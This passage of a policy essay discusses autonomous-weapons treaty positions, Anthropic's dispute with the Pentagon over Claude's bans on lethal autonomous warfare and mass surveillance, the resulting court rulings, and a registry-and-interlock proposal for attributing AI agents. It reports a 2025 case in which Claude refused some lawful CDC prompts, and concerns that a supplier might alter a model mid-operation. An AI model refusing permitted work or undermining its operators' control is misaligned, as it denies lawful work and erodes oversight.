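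The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement on autonomous weapons, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. American officials add that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and that a ban could prevent this. They also dislike the phrase "meaningful human control", because a weapon steered by hand is not necessarily more accurate or lawful. Russia considers new restrictions premature and does not want them to hold back legitimate technology.

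The American point about precision is a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it does not count against banning unpredictable ones. The claim that existing law is enough is harder to accept. The law bans excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify details an engineer would need, such as how reliable a weapon must be, how much an operator must understand, or how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised.

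The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined. The experts have at least agreed on a working definition. It covers weapons that can find, choose and attack targets with deadly results and without an operator intervening. Lundgren and Wood object that this is still too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

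### A supplier's limits on a state

Companies that build AI systems can also set norms for the governments that buy them. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over such norms since late 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

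On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use a defence production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

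Both sides have substantial arguments. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also said that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said the company had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

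The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not fit this description. It also found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

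On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind this designation is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but said that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

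Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean subversive and deceptive acts, not open enforcement of a restriction. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

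Anthropic cited the unpredictability of language models as a reason to keep Claude away from lethal decisions. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas suggested that it was also a reason for the Pentagon to worry about relying on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

It also matters whether a supplier writes its norm into a contract or trains it into the model. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have depended on the Pentagon to supervise itself. A model trained to follow a norm may refuse a request even if the contract permits it. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court saw no sign of malice,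 but the incident shows that a supplier can unintentionally restrict a government's lawful work.

Whichever side wins, a supplier's restrictions are a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon can avoid a restriction by changing supplier. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and would have a democratic authority that a company's terms lack.

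### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose a technical way to connect the four questions. They focus mainly on AI agents, systems that choose and take actions without a person approving each one, and they include autonomous vehicles and weapons in this category. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or under what authority it acts. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap.

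Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture has ten components. The central ones work roughly as follows:

1. An independent public registry lists each AI system and links it to at least one legally responsible person or company.
2. A legal document in machine-readable form, such as a contract, is cryptographically attached to the system. It sets out what the system may do and can refer to the laws that apply.
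3. Before each significant action, a program called a legal interlock checks the action against the document and can block it.
4. When the system deals with another organisation, it presents proof of its authority.
5. The responsible person can revoke that authority.

In defence, the attached document would be the mission plan, and chips in the weapon would enforce it when communications fail. Suppose a plan names the responsible officer and lets a drone attack army trucks in one valley until six o'clock. The interlock could reliably block an attack at seven or in the next valley, and the record would show whose plan it was. But the interlock would still depend on the drone's recognition software to distinguish an army truck from an ambulance, and it cannot use anything in a registry to determine whether the expected deaths are excessive.

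The proposal is therefore better at establishing who answers for an act than whether the act is lawful. Blycha and colleagues do not claim to have a way to make AI systems behave ethically, and they expect that some systems will still act unlawfully, as some people do. They also want the registry to be independent of AI companies, because nobody should judge their own case. This sensible principle would apply equally to an army that kept its own registry.

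Their claim that responsible use requires such infrastructure seems too strong. California and Britain can already identify the company behind a driverless car without cryptography, because the car has a number plate and its operator needs a permit. The architecture would add more where agents from several organisations deal with each other and no permit identifies the responsible party, as when a customer's agent asks a bank to make a payment.

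There is also no evidence yet that it reduces harm. Simulations comparing it with existing safeguards were still running when the paper appeared. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on how many participants register. This is a serious limitation in war, because an enemy has no reason to register. It is less of a problem in policing, because a government can require every agency to register its software. A record of who authorised each search would then help a wrongly flagged person find out whom to sue.
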